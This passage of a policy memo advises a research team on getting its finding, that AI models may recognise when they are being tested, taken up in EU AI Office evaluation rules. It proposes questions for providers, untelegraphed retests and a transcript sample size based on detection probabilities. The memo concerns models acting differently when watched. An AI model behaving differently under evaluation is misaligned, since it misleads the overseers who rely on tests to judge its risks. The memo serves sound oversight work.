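The summary for the panel member could follow four aims for EU evaluation standards: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. RAND researchers proposed these aims, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*. The finding is about external validity, or whether a test result holds outside the test. The code lets others reproduce the finding, and testing a second model would show whether the method carries over. In January the panel may still be defining its first projects. The team shouldn't ask for a qualified alert, because a general weakness in testing isn't yet a concrete risk from one model, though a dangerous ability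 that a provider's tests had missed might be.

The AI Safety unit gets one question it can copy: "For each evaluation in your model report, how often did the model show signs of recognising a test, and how did you check?" The Office is still examining the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may soon write more questions.

The Office hasn't said how it will collect comments for the 2027 review of the Code, but the team can send its wording by March anyway. One change would ask providers to repeat important tests without the signs that give a test away. The other concerns the sample of test transcripts that providers include in their model reports. Campos put the random part of this sample at about five. If a model mentions the test in 20% of its transcripts, the chance that at least one of *n* random transcripts shows it is

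1 − 0.8ⁿ

Officials have a 67% chance of catching the problem with five transcripts and about a 96% chance with 14. The team can therefore propose a number of transcripts and explain the choice. It should also acknowledge that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, which this method would not detect.

Several other channels don't fit. The consultation that closes on 15 January 2027 concerns high-risk systems. The team can file a formal complaint about a model only if it offers an AI system built on one. A harmonised standard would take years. All the steps in the table might take a week in total, not counting the research or the workshop.

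The team should decide now what it would count as success in December 2027. A remark in a workshop report that models may recognise tests would be weak evidence of the team's influence, because experts were already saying so in 2025. The team's proposed question appearing in a request for information would be much stronger evidence, but these requests are confidential and the team may never see one. The clearest sign would be a request for 14 transcripts in a revised Code, or an instruction in guidance for evaluators to compare tests with deployment logs, provided nobody else had proposed it first. The colleague in Utrecht, as an EU resident, could then request the Office's documents on that passage and look for the paper in them.

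Providers might also start publishing how often their models recognise tests. If they do so before the Office asks for it in a public text, they probably had their own reasons, and the paper may have reached them directly. If neither the Office nor the providers have taken up any of the proposals by then, the team should assume the week it spent had no effect and think hard before spending another.
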